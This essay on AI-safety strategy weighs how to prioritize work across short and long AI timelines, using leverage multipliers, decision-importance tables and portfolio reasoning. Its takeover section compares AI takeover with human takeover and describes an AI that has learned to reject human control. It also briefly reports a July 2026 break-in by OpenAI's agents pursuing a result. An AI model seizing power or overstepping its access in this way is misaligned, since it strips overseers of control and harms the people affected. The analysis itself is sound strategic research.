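If transformative AI arrives soon, fewer people will have worked on making it safe. The effective altruism community, which funds and staffs much of this work, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At those rates it would be between 2 and 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, and governments would have had longer to take an interest. Each person's contribution therefore makes up a larger share of the total on a short timeline. But this growth is also a reason to prioritize longer timelines, because someone who spends the next few years recruiting could have much more help by 2035.

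Targets are also clearer under short timelines, because people already know which companies are likely to build the AI, roughly how it will work, and who will be in government. Someone preparing for 2045 has to allow for different technology and perhaps a different leading country.

The argument that short timelines are riskier is more complicated, because extra risk can either raise or lower leverage. Delaney points out in *What timelines to act on* that someone who thinks disaster is unlikely overall may expect it to happen mostly on unusually short timelines, which is a reason to focus on those. But someone who thinks disaster is very likely may expect people to survive only if they have a lot of time, which is a reason to focus on long timelines.

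Both can be right under a common model in which a given effort multiplies the odds of success by a fixed factor. The benefit of a small effort is then proportional to p × (1 − p), where p is the current chance of success, and is highest when p is 50%.

| Forecaster | Chance of success on a short timeline | Chance of success on a long timeline | Where a small effort helps more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 60% | 95% | Short, by a factor of 5 |
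| Pessimist | 5% | 40% | Long, by a factor of 5 |

Both forecasters agree that short timelines are more dangerous, but they should work on different timelines. Knowing that short timelines are riskier is therefore not enough to set priorities without an estimate of how high the risk is.

Delaney adds that it is easier to switch from short-term plans to long-term ones than the reverse, because people have time to make new plans if AI takes longer than expected. This argument doesn't apply to work such as building a movement, which nobody can rush at the end. Stricter AI regulation might also have a better chance under a later US administration.

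Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines somewhat stronger and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of a forecast, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. On Greenblatt's forecast for automated AI R&D, that would be around early 2029. Delaney considers this rule very simplistic and thinks people should specialise, with staff at AI companies concentrating on very short timelines and high-school students on longer ones, even if they agree about the dates.

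### How much depends on the multipliers

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?* offers a way to include leverage in a forecast by starting with the dates of important decisions about AI rather than of capabilities. Some of those decisions come before AI is very powerful, and others come afterwards, when people decide what to do with it.

Greenblatt roughly endorsed putting 15% of this "decision importance" before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after that. Multiplier then multiplies each share by an estimate of leverage. Work for the years before 2029 counts three times as much as work for 2029–2036, because the field is smaller and the targets are clearer, and work for the years after 2036 counts a third as much. Dividing the results (45, 25, 20 and 13.3) by their total of 103.3 turns them back into percentages. The last column repeats the calculation with milder multipliers.

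| Period | Decision importance | With multipliers of 3, 1, 1 and 1/3 | With multipliers of 2, 1, 1 and 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 44% | 32% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 24% | 26% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 13% | 21% |

The original multipliers move the years before 2029 from last place to first and the years after 2036 from first to last. With the milder multipliers, the earliest period still leads, but by much less, and the latest period gets more than 1.5 times the weight it had with the original ones. Multiplier says the original numbers may be "totally wrong", since they come from a 2024 staff survey at the funder Coefficient Giving that asked a slightly different question.

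A particular decision may depend on them less than the table suggests. Multiplier gives the example of someone choosing between starting a policy job in January 2027 and doing a two-year master's degree first. The degree would make each later year of work 40% more useful, but this advantage would disappear after 2036.

If the person plans for transformative AI at the end of 2033, the options tie, because seven ordinary years are worth the same as five years at 1.4. On decision importance alone, the degree scores slightly higher, at 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 against 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 for the job. The job scores higher with both the original multipliers (87 to 61) and the milder ones (79 to 66).

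The job is the better choice whenever work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in 2029–2036, so the person doesn't need to know whether the right multiplier is 2 or 3. A funder considering research that will be useful only after 2036 has a harder decision, because it depends on whether the last period gets 13% or 21%.

MacAskill and Taylor's estimates would shift some priority back towards the medium term. Increasing the value of the 2033–2036 period by 54%, the larger of their two figures, raises its score from 20 to 31. That is still below the score for the years before 2029 if the early multiplier is 3 (45), but about equal to it if the multiplier is 2 (30). This check is rough because "decision importance" may already include some of the value at stake.

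### Whether one takeover is worse than another

Severity can also change an order based on likelihood. If a forecaster gives AI takeover a 10% chance and takeover by a small group of people a 6% chance, but takeover by people would be twice as bad, then takeover by people should count for more.

Tom Davidson thinks a human takeover might be worse than an AI takeover (*Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Forethought). Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness and cruelty, whereas companies train AI to be kind and honest, and can watch its behaviour much more closely than society watches a child's. Davidson therefore expects a typical AI to have better values than a typical person.

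But the comparison should be between the AI systems and the people that would actually seize power. People who seize power are more likely to be callous, vengeful or sadistic. An AI that seizes power has clearly learned not to accept human control, but it may still have learned some of the other values its developers wanted. Davidson also expects it to make fewer catastrophic mistakes, because it would have to be extremely capable to take over. A human ruler could get the same benefit by following an AI's advice.

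A serious objection to this argument, from Davidson, is that developers may train future AI mostly on automated tasks that reward it for getting things done, with only a little training in kindness. An AI with those drives might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to people. The break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 makes this worry look more pressing because it showed how far a system may go to get a result, though it did not show what a system would do with lasting power.

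Davidson still leans towards thinking AI takeover would be less bad. The essay is mostly about how well the winner would use the distant future, with little on whether people alive today would survive, so someone who cares mainly about that could reasonably conclude the opposite. The comparison is too uncertain to justify ranking one danger far above the other, but it is a good reason not to assume that loss of control is the worst outcome merely because AI is less familiar than a dictator.

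### Choices that hold up under several orders

Because these estimates are so rough, people can look for actions that help whichever change comes first. A reader of Delaney's article suggested a table with actions as rows and timelines as columns. The version below has possible orders as columns instead, and its entries are rough judgements of how useful each action would be.

| Action | Powerful agents come first | Economic upheaval comes first | Better tools for judgement come first |
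|---|---|---|---|
| Improve security and monitoring inside AI companies | High | Medium | Medium |
| Put automated weapons under the oversight of courts and legislatures | High | High | Medium |
| Stockpile masks and build systems to detect new diseases | Medium | High | High |
| Win the trust of today's senior officials | High | Low | Low |
| Test whether forecasting assistants mislead people | Low | Medium | High |

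The first three are useful in every column, so they are good choices for someone with no firm view about the order. Delaney thinks that work on US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, while work inside AI companies can matter even on very short ones. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend making it easier for civil servants to use advanced AI. Staff in sensitive jobs often can't use the best public models, and changing the rules and training people takes time whatever happens next.

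The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a pause in frontier AI development, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that a plan is probably too delicate if every small change in the forecasts affects it. This is sensible advice about small changes, but a less convincing reason to stop forecasting, because even a pause does more good at some times than at others.

An action that is useful in every order isn't always the best one. Suppose two orders are equally likely. A flexible project is worth 4 in both, while two specialised projects are each worth 10 in a different order and nothing in the other. A funder who splits the money equally between the specialised projects gets 5 in either order, which is more than the flexible project's 4. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord likewise recommends planning a portfolio for the whole community. A person who can take only one job can't split their work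 this way, but can still choose the specialised work that other people are neglecting.

Some plans can also wait for a signal. In an "if-then commitment", a company or government promises to take a particular step if a specific event occurs, such as a model showing a dangerous new ability. Until then, it has to do little more than run the tests needed to detect the signal. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what would mark the start of an intelligence explosion, for example AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers. Otherwise, each advance may seem too small to justify a response.

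Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's measured AI research by August, but people still supervised the work, so that figure did not mean the world was halfway to the signal. Before acting on the signal, a government would have to decide how to measure it and get the companies to share their data.
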